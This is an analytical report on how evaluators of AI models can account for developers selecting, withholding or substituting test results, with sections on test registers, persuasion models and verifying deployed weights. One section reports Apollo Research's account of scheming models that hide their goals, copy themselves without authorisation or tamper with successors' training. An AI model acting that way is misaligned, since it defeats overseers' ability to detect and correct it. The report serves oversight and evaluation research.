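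The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMSYS (2024), which ran the site at the time, had published a policy of testing unreleased models anonymously and giving the results to the developer in private. Arena said that every company could use this service and that there was no secret policy. But it also promised to state explicitly in future that companies could test several variants, and Singh and colleagues suspected that only some companies had known this. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and Arena was defending its own product. The practice was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside just over 400 public ones.

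Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time, but Arena did neither. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 Arena has marked the scores of models that were on the site anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test multiple variants and receive the results privately.

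New votes correct well for luck because, like a rerun, they produce a result the developer can't select. In the release example, one pass picked from five private runs leaves the probability that the model is safe at 0.54. If the evaluator then repeats the test once and the model passes, the probability rises to about 0.78 and the evaluator approves. The evaluator's average payoff is slightly above 0, compared with −0.80 for one who took the first pass at face value.

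The label doesn't help a reader interpret a score on the day of release, when the score gets the most attention. That reader knows that the company may have picked the variant from several, but not how many. Arena knows the number and could publish it next to the score.

### What happened in medicine

Drug trials show how far selection can distort a body of evidence, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds results that journals never published. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's records with the journals' for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

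| The FDA's view of the result | Published in line with that view | Published as a success despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA judged that 51 percent had. The published reports also overstated how well the drugs worked, by 32 percent overall and by 11 to 69 percent for individual drugs. The FDA agreed that 37 (77 percent) of the 48 trials the journals presented as successes had succeeded.

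Turner and colleagues couldn't determine whether companies and researchers had not submitted the failed trials or journals had rejected them. The bias is the same either way, so an evaluator of AI models has to allow for selection even when it trusts the developer's motives.

Publishing a trial doesn't guarantee that readers can see its result. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of antidepressant trials, found that 23 of the 32 trials without an article of their own had appeared in articles that combined several trials. Readers could find the individual result on the original main question for just 22 percent of the trials published only in this way. An AI company could similarly obscure individual results by publishing one average over many tests or many versions of a model.

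Reporting has improved for newer antidepressants, though not enough. In a follow-up with the same main title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 negative ones.

American law now requires many clinical trials to post their results on a public register within a year, whether or not a journal publishes them. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that of the 4,209 trials due to report by September 2019, 41 percent had reported on time and 64 percent had reported at all. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and trials run by the American government did worst, with 31 percent on time. The FDA could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day, but DeVito and colleagues found no sign that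 it had enforced the rule.

Even so, the register lets outsiders count missing results. DeVito and colleagues could count 1,523 of them because the trials were on record. Nobody could count the missing results of AI companies' private tests without a similar list.

### What would a register of AI test runs need?

Developers would need to enter each test in a register before the test begins, giving the model version, the tasks, the pass mark and the planned number of runs. A list of completed tests isn't enough, because a developer could leave out the failures. The entry needs the pass mark because a developer that chooses it after seeing the scores can present a failure as a success. In the same way, 11 of the antidepressant trials were published as successes although the FDA hadn't accepted them as such.

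The register would also need a separate result for every run, including those the developer abandoned. Numbering the runs would help. Dai and colleagues mention a 2023 model by Lou in which a sender who discloses one result must also disclose all the earlier ones. Under that rule, a developer in the release example who showed a pass on its fifth run would also have to show the failures before it. A single failure in that example proves that the AI model is unsafe, so the developer would gain nothing by rerunning the test.

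Someone other than the developer must be able to check how many tests were run, because private test runs, unlike clinical trials, involve no patients or hospitals that could reveal them. For example, the evaluator could keep the test questions secret and run every test itself, so that it knows the number of runs. That would be close to the case in which Dai and colleagues find that the developer can prove it has hidden nothing.

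A correct count of registered runs still wouldn't stop a developer from rehearsing in private. Suppose a developer can choose among five tests, a third of unsafe models pass each test, and a model always gets the same result when it repeats a test. The developer tries all five in private and registers only one that the model has passed. The register then shows one planned run and one pass, but the correct probability that the model is safe is 0.54, the same as if the developer had shown the best of five results. If results varied independently from one run to the next, rehearsals would do no harm, because passing a rehearsal wouldn't make the model any more likely to pass the registered run. The evaluator can get closer to that case by drawing new tasks after the developer registers the test.

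AI companies also test their models constantly during training, and a register of every run would be enormous. A narrower rule could cover only tests a company wants to cite as evidence of safety. The company could then experiment freely, but the evaluator would ignore results from tests that weren't registered beforehand. This rule wouldn't cover dangers that the company discovered in unregistered tests. Dai and colleagues point out a similar weakness in drug regulation. Drug companies register the trials they need for approval, but they have sometimes concealed or delayed the findings of later ones, as Merck did with data linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

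The register wouldn't have to be public. An evaluator could keep it confidential and publish only the number of runs and failures. This would protect trade secrets and hazardous details while still letting readers adjust for selection.

Under the American trial register, one sponsor is legally responsible for each trial and must report the results by a set date. The law treats the sponsor as in breach even if the trial only looks overdue because its entry is out of date. An AI register could copy these rules, but it would also need someone willing to impose the penalties, since more than a third of the trials that DeVito and colleagues checked had still reported no results.

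## Whose promises matter, the developer's or the evaluator's?

A register of test runs would hold developers to one promise, to report every result. The persuasion model also relies on two other promises, which Arieli and Stewart distinguish from the first: that the evaluator knows which test the developer ran, and that the developer can't falsify the result. Different practices secure each promise, and breaking each one has a different effect in the release example.

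| Developer's promise | Practices that help secure it | Models approved if only this promise fails |
|---|---|---|
| The test design is public | Publishing the tasks and pass mark beforehand | None |
| Every result is reported | A register of runs, or an evaluator that runs every test itself | Still up to 2/3 |
| Results can't be falsified | Complete logs, or an evaluator that runs every test itself | None |

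If an evaluator suspects a developer of hiding runs, the developer can make up for the incomplete reporting by offering a stricter test. This doesn't work if the test's design is secret, because the developer would then do best with a test that every model passes, and an evaluator that realised this would ignore the pass. The evaluator would also ignore a pass if the developer could report one whatever the result was.

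### Reports that are only probably genuine

An evaluator is often fairly sure, but not certain, that a report is genuine. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models this with a sender who announces a test and an institution that carries it out. With probability χ, the institution withstands pressure and reports the real result. Otherwise the sender, who by then knows the truth, chooses the report. The receiver can't tell which happened.

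In the release example, the institution might be a company's own safety team. A developer that controls the report always writes "pass". If safe models always pass the genuine test and unsafe ones pass it with probability *q*, then

P(pass if unsafe) = χ*q* + (1 − χ).

A pass persuades the evaluator only if this is at most 1/3, so the developer's best choice is

*q* = 1 − 2/(3χ).

| Probability that the report is genuine (χ) | Unsafe models that pass the genuine test | Probability of safety if the evaluator knew the pass was genuine | Share of models approved |
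|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| 0.9 | 7/27 | 0.79 | 2/3 |
| 0.8 | 1/6 | 0.86 | 2/3 |
| 0.7 | 1/21 | 0.95 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Below 2/3 | No test is strict enough | – | 0 |

As χ falls to 2/3, the test gets just strict enough to offset the risk of interference, so the evaluator's average payoff stays at 0. At χ = 2/3 the test is perfect and can't get stricter. Below 2/3, interference alone gives more than a third of unsafe models a pass, so the evaluator refuses every model, including the safe ones.

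An institution that is honest 60 percent of the time is therefore no more useful here than one that is never honest. When χ = 0, the report is no better evidence than the developer's unsupported claim that its model is safe.

Lipnowski and colleagues call such a sudden drop a collapse of trust. They prove that one occurs, for some prior and some level of credibility, unless the sender would get her favourite decision even when the receiver knew the truth. The first small doubt rarely causes a collapse, though. Trust survives such a doubt if the receiver would grant the sender's favourite decision while still considering every state possible, as our evaluator does at 3/4.

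Higher stakes require much more certainty. If approving an unsafe model were worth −99 instead of −3, the evaluator would need a 99 percent probability of safety to approve it. No pass could then justify approval if the chance of interference was above 1 in 99.

An institution's average reliability can also mislead. Suppose a safety team always reports honestly on safe models but gives in to pressure on 40 percent of unsafe ones. If half the models are unsafe, the team is honest 80 percent of the time, but its passes are less reliable than that figure suggests because every dishonest report passes an unsafe model. A team's record on models that passed easily is weak evidence of how it would handle a failure.

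Less credibility sometimes helps the receiver of a report. In the main example in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests heavily if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, a little if the probability is at least 1/4 but below 3/4, and nothing if the probability is lower. If the bank is fully credible, the report that is best for the leader leads the firm to put that probability at either 3/4 or 1/4. The firm therefore makes a small investment even after bad news, and its average profit is 1/4, the same as with no report.

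If the bank is genuine only two thirds of the time, good news from that report no longer persuades the firm to invest heavily. The leader then does best to commission a report that reveals the truth. Good news again raises the firm's probability that the economy is good to 3/4, but bad news now proves that the economy is bad, and the firm invests nothing. The firm's average profit rises to 1/3.

The evaluator in the release example cannot gain this way. A failed test already proves that the model is unsafe, so a less trusted developer has no further bad news to report. An evaluator that can also grant a limited release may gain, because otherwise a developer could keep the limited release by reporting vague bad news.

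The model takes χ as given, but a sender can also earn credibility. *Persuasion for the long run* studies a sender whose only reason to be accurate today is to protect a public record of past accuracy. If the record is complete, keeping the sender honest often requires punishments that cause losses, even when nobody misjudges its accuracy. A record that contains only coarse summary statistics can avoid those losses. Both kinds of record depend on someone finding out whether past reports were accurate. For an AI model with a rare but serious danger, that may take years or never happen.

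### When the evaluator sees only the pass rate

A published pass rate can partly replace a public test design. Lin and Liu (2024), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a disclosure policy credible if the sender can't gain by tampering with messages while keeping their overall distribution the same. A university that publishes its grade distribution can't secretly give everyone an A, but it could still give the A's to the wrong students.

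Whether a developer would change which systems pass while keeping the pass rate the same depends on its interests. Lin and Liu describe a used-car dealer with the same numbers as the prosecutor: 30 percent of his cars are good, and the test that would sell the most cars passes 60 percent. The dealer earns the same from selling any car, but an unsold good car is worth more to him than an unsold bad one. He would therefore fail the good cars and pass the same number of additional bad ones in their place. The pass rate would still be 60 percent, so buyers couldn't use it to detect the swap, and buyers who expect the swap ignore the ratings.

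A school that wants all its students hired, especially the able ones, has no reason to make such a swap, so its grades stay informative even though employers see only how many students received each grade.

The developer in the release example gets a payoff of 1 from any approval, so it has nothing to gain from a swap. Lin and Liu prove that every policy is credible when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. If the developer had very many models and the evaluator could see that exactly two thirds passed, the developer would do as well as it would with a public test design.

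Real developers may resemble either the dealer or the school. Suppose unsafe models earn more once released, perhaps because they lack safeguards that customers dislike. The developer would then rather pass an unsafe model than a safe one, and a published pass rate would make no difference. But if a disaster would cost the developer more than those extra earnings, its incentives are like the school's. Legal liability for harm could therefore make a developer more careful and its test results more believable.

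AI companies also release too few models for this to work well. Suppose a developer has three models, each safe with probability 1/2, and must pass exactly two. Even if it passes safe models first, sometimes fewer than two are safe, so a model that passes is safe with probability 11/16, or about 0.69, and the evaluator refuses it. The developer would have to pass only one of the three, which would raise the probability to 7/8.

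### An evaluator that demands proof

The evaluator can make promises too, such as promising to apply a bar above its own threshold of 3/4. *Ex-Ante Design of Persuasion Games* (Gao and Luo, 2023) gives the example of a buyer who promises to buy a used car only if an inspection proves it is good. The seller doesn't yet know the car's quality and chooses how precise the inspection will be. Any remaining doubt means no sale, so the seller chooses an inspection that reveals everything.

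In the release example, an evaluator that commits to approving only on proof of safety gets a perfect test in the same way. Its average payoff rises from 0 to 1/2, while the share of models the developer gets approved falls from 2/3 to 1/2. More generally, if the evaluator sets its bar at a probability *b* of at least 3/4, the developer's best test gives it an average payoff of

2 − 3/(2*b*).

A bar of 0.9 is worth 1/3 and a bar of 0.95 is worth 0.42, so most of the gain is available without requiring certainty.

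The threat works because refusal is the worst outcome for the developer whether or not the model is safe. Gao and Luo show that the receiver is guaranteed the payoff it would get with full information, whatever its own preferences, only if the sender's least favourite outcome is the same in every state. In their model of pollution audits, by contrast, the sender reveals nothing under the best rule.

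### Would the bar hold?

Suppose the evaluator has promised to approve only on proof, and the developer brings a model that is safe with probability 0.9. Approving it is worth 4 × 0.9 − 3 = 0.6 to the evaluator, and refusing it is worth 0. The promise can no longer affect the test, so the evaluator now loses by keeping it. The developer, its customers and perhaps the evaluator's own staff can all truthfully say that the model is probably safe.

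If the developer expects the evaluator to break its promise, the promise is useless, because the developer will bring a model at 3/4 and the evaluator will again gain 0.

Even if the developer thinks the evaluator will probably break its promise to insist on proof, the promise can still get the evaluator a perfect test. Suppose the developer thinks the evaluator will insist on proof with probability *h* and otherwise settle for 3/4. A perfect test wins approval half the time in either case. A test aimed at 3/4 wins approval 2/3 × (1 − *h*) of the time, so the perfect test wins approval more often when *h* is above 1/4.

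The evaluator would find it harder to rebuild this belief after giving way. It loses 0.6 once by refusing the 0.9 model, but gains 1/2 on every later model if the developer believes it will enforce the bar. If giving way would destroy that belief for good, the evaluator does better by holding firm as long as it expects at least two more models. An evaluator under contract for a single release has no such reason to hold firm. It could instead leave the decision to someone who doesn't benefit from the release, or rely on a law that fixes the bar.

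Many outside evaluators can't block a release, but they control what they publish. Such an evaluator could promise to call a model safe only if the evidence meets a stated standard. This promise would affect the developer's choice of test only to the extent that the developer valued the endorsement.

An evaluator does worse with a bar that no test can reach than with a lower one that a test can reach. Gao and Luo rule out this problem by assuming that the sender can run any test, including a perfect one. But if the best available test passes every safe model and 5 percent of unsafe ones, a pass raises the probability of safety to just over 0.95. A bar at that level is worth about 0.43 to the evaluator. With a bar of 0.96, the evaluator would approve nothing and get 0.

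Doubts about the developer's honesty also limit how high the evaluator can set its bar. If the probability χ that a report is genuine is 0.8, the probability of safety after a pass is only 5/6, even when the test is perfect. The evaluator can then gain at most 1/5 by committing to a bar, instead of 1/2. If χ is below 2/3, it gains nothing by committing, however firm its promise.

### Checking one claim out of several

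The evaluator needs a promise less if the developer already holds the evidence, because a developer with proof of safety will show it anyway. A promise may add nothing even when the evaluator can see only part of the evidence.

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can check only one of a speaker's claims. To adapt one of its examples, suppose a model has three safeguards, each of which independently works with probability 1/2. The model is acceptable if at least two work, so half of all models are acceptable. The developer knows which safeguards work, but the evaluator has time to check only one.

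An evaluator that checks a safeguard of its own choice makes the wrong decision 1/4 of the time. If it lets the developer choose which safeguard it checks, it approves every model with at least one that works and is wrong 3/8 of the time. It does better by asking the developer to name two working safeguards and checking one of them at random. Every acceptable model passes. A developer with only one working safeguard has to name a broken one as well, and the evaluator finds the broken one half the time, so the error rate falls to 3/16.

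No rule has a lower error rate. Suppose only safeguards 1 and 2 work in one model. A developer whose model has only safeguard 1 can make the same claim and pass any check of safeguard 1, and a developer whose model has only safeguard 2 can do the same for safeguard 2. For any rule, the chances of a wrong decision on these three models therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle. Applying it to each pair of safeguards gives a minimum error rate of 3/16.

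The evaluator doesn't have to commit to this rule in advance. If developers of acceptable models tell the truth, a failed check proves that the developer lied, so the evaluator wants to refuse. After a successful check, the model is acceptable with probability 8/11, so an evaluator that considers wrongful approval and wrongful refusal equally bad wants to approve. It also has no reason to prefer checking either named safeguard. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the best rule is credible in this sense throughout their model.

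With the payoffs in the release example, 8/11 is just short of 3/4, so the evaluator would refuse. The reasoning behind the L-principle shows that no other single-check rule would help, because correct approvals can't outnumber wrong ones by more than three to one, and each wrong approval loses three times as much as a correct one gains. An evaluator with time to check both named safeguards would make no mistakes and get 1/2, so all the benefit comes from the second check.

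### Evidence the developer selects

In a later model of persuasion, the speaker chooses which evidence to show. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) gives an example with five facts, which we can treat as five tests, each of which an AI system is equally likely to pass or fail. The evaluator wants to approve a system that passed at least three, but the developer can show the evaluator only two passes.

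If the evaluator accepts any two passes, it wrongly approves every model with exactly two, which is 10 of the 32 possible sets of results. If it instead numbers the tests and accepts only neighbouring pairs, such as tests 2 and 3, it makes a mistake in only 5 of the 32 cases. It wrongly approves the four models whose only passes are two neighbouring tests, and it wrongly rejects an acceptable model that passed only tests 1, 3 and 5.

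A developer with a neighbouring pair of passes would have shown it, so the evaluator is right to be suspicious of a developer that shows tests 1 and 3. Of the seven sets of results with at least two passes but no neighbouring pair, six have exactly two passes. The evaluator therefore has no reason to abandon its rule and approve this developer. With the payoffs in the release example, the rule also benefits the evaluator. Of the 19 sets of results approved under it, 15 are acceptable, a probability of 0.79, and the evaluator's average payoff is 3/32.

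Developers still have to know the evaluator's rule to follow it. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2024) compares evaluators that can commit to a decision rule with those that can't. The best equilibrium without commitment produces as many correct decisions as commitment would, but the worst may produce only half as many. An evaluator may therefore gain from announcing its rule even when it doesn't need to commit to it.

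### When is the evaluator's promise unnecessary?

*Mechanism Design for Acquisition of/Stochastic Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) explains what these results have in common. Suppose the evaluator commits to its best rule, and several responses are equally good for the developer. If they are also equally good for the evaluator, some equilibrium without commitment gives the evaluator the same payoff.

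Approve-or-refuse decisions meet this condition when the developer knows the state of its model. Each kind of developer must have the same chance of approval from every best response, so the evaluator's payoff is the same too. The earlier theorems reach the condition in different ways, according to Ben-Porath and colleagues:

- Glazer and Rubinstein assume two possible decisions, a speaker who always wants acceptance, and evidence that doesn't depend on chance.
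- Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) allow more decisions if the sender cares only about the decision, and if the receiver is indifferent between any two decisions that leave the sender indifferent.
- Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman's other 2019 article, *Mechanisms with Evidence*, allows several senders. Each sender's payoff enters the receiver's with a weight that depends on what that sender knows, and the receiver may also care about the decision directly.

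Graded decisions can make a promise valuable again when the evidence depends on chance. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe an employer who wants to pay each worker exactly what she is worth. A less productive worker can gamble on a reference that sometimes makes her look better than she is. An employer who could commit would promise her the gamble's average wage if she admitted her low productivity. She would do equally well, and the employer would avoid the largest overpayments.

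An AI evaluator that sets the scope of a release might similarly promise moderate restrictions to a developer that admits a problem. If the promise were not binding, the evaluator would be tempted to use the admission to impose tighter restrictions, and a developer that expected this would say nothing.

### Evidence that nobody has produced yet

The evaluator's promise doesn't become valuable just because the developer must produce new evidence. Ben-Porath and colleagues' theorem covers a sender who knows her own type but must still search for evidence or run a test with an uncertain result. If the evaluator can only approve or refuse, its best equilibrium without a promise is as good for it as the best it could do with one.

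The promise becomes valuable in Gao and Luo's example because the seller doesn't know the car's quality when choosing the inspection. A developer that knows its model is safe loses nothing by choosing a perfect test, so the evaluator can take a weaker test as a bad sign. A developer that doesn't know has to choose the same test whether its model is safe or unsafe. The evaluator learns nothing about the model from that choice, and the developer would lose approval for some unsafe models by choosing a perfect test.

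| What the developer knows when it chooses the test | Evaluator's best payoff without a promise | With a promise to approve only on proof |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is safe | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only that the probability of safety is 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Even with an informed developer, the evaluator isn't certain to get 1/2. In another equilibrium, all developers use the test that a third of unsafe models pass. A developer with a safe model already wins approval with that test, so it has no reason to switch to a stricter one. If the evaluator announces that it will accept only a perfect test, developers with safe models have a reason to switch, and the evaluator can then treat any developer that doesn't as having an unsafe model.

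AI developers usually fall somewhere between these two cases. A company has normally run standard capability tests long before an outside evaluator arrives, so the evaluator mostly needs assurance that the company has reported those results fully and honestly. However, the company may know no more than the evaluator about a rare form of sabotage it has never tested for. In that case, the evaluator's bar can change what evidence the company produces, but only if the evaluator announces it before the company designs the test.

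## Was the tested model the one that is used?

So far, this report has assumed that the evaluator tests the same model that people go on to use. In practice, a developer may hand over an unfinished version, change the model after the test, or sell it with different settings. A pass is then direct evidence about the tested version, and is evidence about the version in use only if the two are alike in the way that matters. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) states that all forms of evaluation rely on the assumption that what an AI does in testing is informative about its effects in use.

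### How strong must the link be?

Suppose the used version has the same safety status as the tested one with probability *q*. Otherwise it is like a fresh model, safe with probability 1/2. If the evaluator's probability that the tested version is safe is *p*, then

P(used version safe) = *qp* + (1 − *q*)/2.

In the release example, this has to reach 3/4, which requires

*q* ≥ 1 ÷ (4*p* − 2).

A more pessimistic evaluator might assume that any version without this link is unsafe. It then needs *qp* to reach 3/4.

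| Probability that the tested version is safe | Smallest *q* if an unlinked version is like a fresh model | Smallest *q* if an unlinked version is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The test that is best for the developer leaves the evaluator's confidence at exactly 3/4, the minimum for approval, so any doubt that the tested model is the one used makes it refuse. A developer that expects this doubt must offer a stricter test, as with hidden runs. Under the milder assumption, no test is strict enough once *q* falls below 1/2. An evaluator that overlooks the problem can do worse than if it refused every model. With a perfect test, its average payoff is *q* − 1/2, which is negative at *q* = 0.3.

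Each update weakens the link between the model that was tested and the one that is used. If each update has a 0.9 probability of preserving that link, the probability *q* that it still holds is 0.53 after six updates and 0.48 after seven. At the seventh update, even a perfect test stops supporting approval, although nobody has hidden or falsified anything.

Deliberate substitution weakens a test result more than accidental change does. Suppose developers of safe models submit the real product, while a share *f* of developers of unsafe models submit a safe stand-in. If the test is perfect, the probability that a product is safe after a pass is 1/(1 + *f*), which drops below 3/4 once *f* exceeds 1/3. The evaluator should therefore refuse if the tested and used versions differ in safety for more than one model in six. With accidental changes, the limit is one model in four, because some of those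 changes turn an unsafe tested version into a safe product.

### Which way does each gap point?

The evaluator can sometimes allow for a gap between versions if it knows which way the gap biases the result.

| What the evaluator tested | What people use | Likely error in a safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Final model | Understates dangerous abilities; may misjudge behaviour either way |
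| Model without safeguards | Product with safeguards | Overstates the danger from customers |
| Model with safeguards | The same model without them, after a theft or inside the company | Understates the danger |
| Model with few tools or little computing time | Product with more of both | Understates dangerous abilities |
| Model on the day of release | Model after several updates | Unknown |
| Released model | A stronger model used only inside the company | Understates the danger from the company's own use |

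If a model without safeguards can't do something dangerous, the same model with safeguards probably can't either, so testing the version without them is the cautious choice. Testing both versions also shows how much difference the safeguards make. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside groups testing GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks received both versions. OpenAI also gave GPT-5's testers early checkpoints, but it doesn't say how these differed from the model it released. By default, it gives testers models that it intends for the public or considers ready for production.

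Settings matter because a model with web search or more time to reason can do things that the bare model can't. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends more testing after significant updates or new features, such as longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. It also recommends retesting when outsiders find new ways to draw out a model's abilities, which makes the old result out of date even if the developer has changed nothing.

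### Two models under one name

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised a high score on Chatbot Arena for Maverick, one of the new models. Meta's announcement said that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". This was not the version that people could download. Within days, the site's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. That version had ranked second, while the downloadable version ranked 32nd when the site added it.

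Meta had also tried many private variants, but the difference between the tested and downloadable versions would have misled readers even if Meta had tried only one. More votes would only have made the customised version's score more precise. They would not have measured how good the downloadable model was.

OpenAI's o3 changed between its announcement and its release. In December 2024, a preview scored 76 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 88 percent with far more computing time. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was a different model. The released model scored 53 percent at its medium setting. A customer who relied on the December figures would have expected too much of it, while a regulator who used them to judge dangerous abilities would have erred on the side of caution.

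### What can the final checkpoint hide?

Testing the exact version that goes on sale ensures that customers use the model that was tested, but Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that it still misses some of the most serious risks. A misaligned model might do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by starting an unauthorised copy of itself or tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo Research points to an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which it says arose too early in development for any test of the final version to catch.

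Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives a fuller version of the argument, focused on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. A scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and people can't interpret its reasoning. Both properties could develop during training, so a checkpoint from partway through might reveal a goal that the final model conceals.

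Suppose a flawed training run shows visible signs of the flaw in a midway checkpoint 80 percent of the time but in the final checkpoint only 20 percent of the time, and a sound run never shows such signs. If the run was initially as likely to be sound as flawed, a clean final checkpoint raises the probability that it was sound to 56 percent, and a clean midway checkpoint raises it to 83 percent. Under the thresholds in the release example, only the clean midway checkpoint would support approval.

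The real percentages are unknown. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that testing earlier doesn't help if a model hides it throughout. Testing a midway checkpoint can also make the final model look worse than it is, because later training may have removed a fault instead of concealing it. To tell whether the fault was removed or concealed, an evaluator needs to know what the developer did in response to it.

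Apollo Research therefore proposes that evaluators inspect the training data and review the developer's decisions, as well as test intermediate checkpoints. A developer might see alarming reasoning, train the model on examples that look better, and repeat this whenever the problem returns. Each step may be reasonable, but enough repetitions in effect train the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless.

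Developers could start by running an outsider's fixed set of tests on their own checkpoints. This needn't delay a release, because the tests can run alongside training. But the developer could still select the evidence by choosing which checkpoints to test, unless the two sides fixed the schedule beforehand. Apollo Research also has a stake in the proposal, since it intends to carry out such assessments itself. It says its pilot at OpenAI covers training and internal use as well as evaluations.

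### Comparing answers from two interfaces

An outsider who can only send questions can still check whether two interfaces seem to serve the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a method that needs only the text of the answers:

1. The auditor sends the same 25 prompts to both interfaces, about ten times each.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of one).
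3. If the models are the same, answers from different interfaces should match about as often as answers from the same interface.
4. The auditor simulates many comparisons in which both sets of answers come from the reference model, and raises an alarm only if the real difference is larger than 95 percent of the simulated ones.

With these sample sizes, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent against compressed or watermarked models. It was much weaker against the mildest compression, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. Swapping in a different model was easier to detect. The test caught about three quarters of the swaps within the Llama family and all of the others.

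Gao and colleagues then audited commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 endpoints, 11 gave detectably different answers from the weights Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints differed more from the original than a different model would have. A provider may have implemented a setting incorrectly, so a difference doesn't prove bad faith.

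For a closed model, the evaluator can save the answers from its own tests and compare them with the product's answers after release. Suppose the test is perfect, but every developer of an unsafe model submits a safe substitute. A pass alone then gives no evidence that the released model is safe. If the comparison catches 77.4 percent of the substitutes and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest developers, a pass followed by a comparison that flags nothing raises the probability of safety to about 0.81, which is enough for approval. But the evaluator can't make this comparison until it can use the product, so any earlier approval would have to be provisional.

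Providers can make detection harder by sending only some requests to another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model under any legitimate setting. Across 26 honest endpoints, it raised false alarms at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a provider diverted one request in ten, it caught the provider at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested. At those rates, if one provider in twenty did this, a flagged provider would have only about a 34 percent chance of actually diverting requests, so a flag justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that the provider switched models.

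*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, used Gao and colleagues' test as a second check and found that some answers differed from the official models'. It warns that passing the test doesn't guarantee that a service supplies the model it advertises, because the test compares only the answers the auditor collected. A provider that recognised the auditor's account could send the auditor's requests to the right model and everyone else's to another.

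### Fixing the weights in advance

A developer can identify a model by its weights. Before the evaluation, it computes a hash of the file that stores them, a short string that in practice no other file will share, and gives the hash to the evaluator. If anyone later hashes the model in use and gets a different string, the file has changed. Hashing takes very little computation and detects a change to even a single weight.

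A matching hash shows only that the model file is the same. It doesn't show that the company's servers loaded that file, and someone who can't see the weights can't compute the hash. The hash also doesn't cover the hidden instructions, filters and tools that surround the model. Any change to the file alters the hash, whether the update is harmless or dangerous, so the evaluator still has to decide when to test again.

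Attested hardware can show a customer whether a server has loaded the model file that was evaluated. The processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer installed. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one from the evaluation. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the customer still has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and to assume that nobody has extracted secrets by observing the chip from outside. Song adds that the method works only on particular graphics processors, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

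The server can also record a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, which an auditor checks by repeating the calculations. The check is approximate because machines produce slightly different numerical results. The auditor needs the weights, the full input and the random numbers the server used. Customers of a closed model never have all three, but an evaluator working inside the company might.

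### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets someone without the weights check that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. Its suggested uses range from consumer products to checking compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. The general method works as follows:

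1. The provider converts the model into an exact calculation with whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic can give slightly different results depending on the hardware and on which requests the server handles together.
2. It publishes a commitment, a hash-like string that fixes the weights without revealing them.
3. When the model answers a request, the provider records the intermediate values and expresses the calculation as equations that hold only if every step is correct.
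4. It commits to this record and then answers random checks on it. A false record would fail them with near certainty.
5. Anyone can verify the proof against the commitment without repeating the calculation.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a competing system and compares it with FlashProve. The error rates are negligible. The chance that a false proof passes Sable's interactive version is about 1 in 10³¹. The costs are far from negligible:

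| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 401 billion parameters | About 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time, compared with ordinary computation | 71–93 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106–477 MiB |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
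| How often the most probable next token differs from the original model's | 7–9% | 14% |

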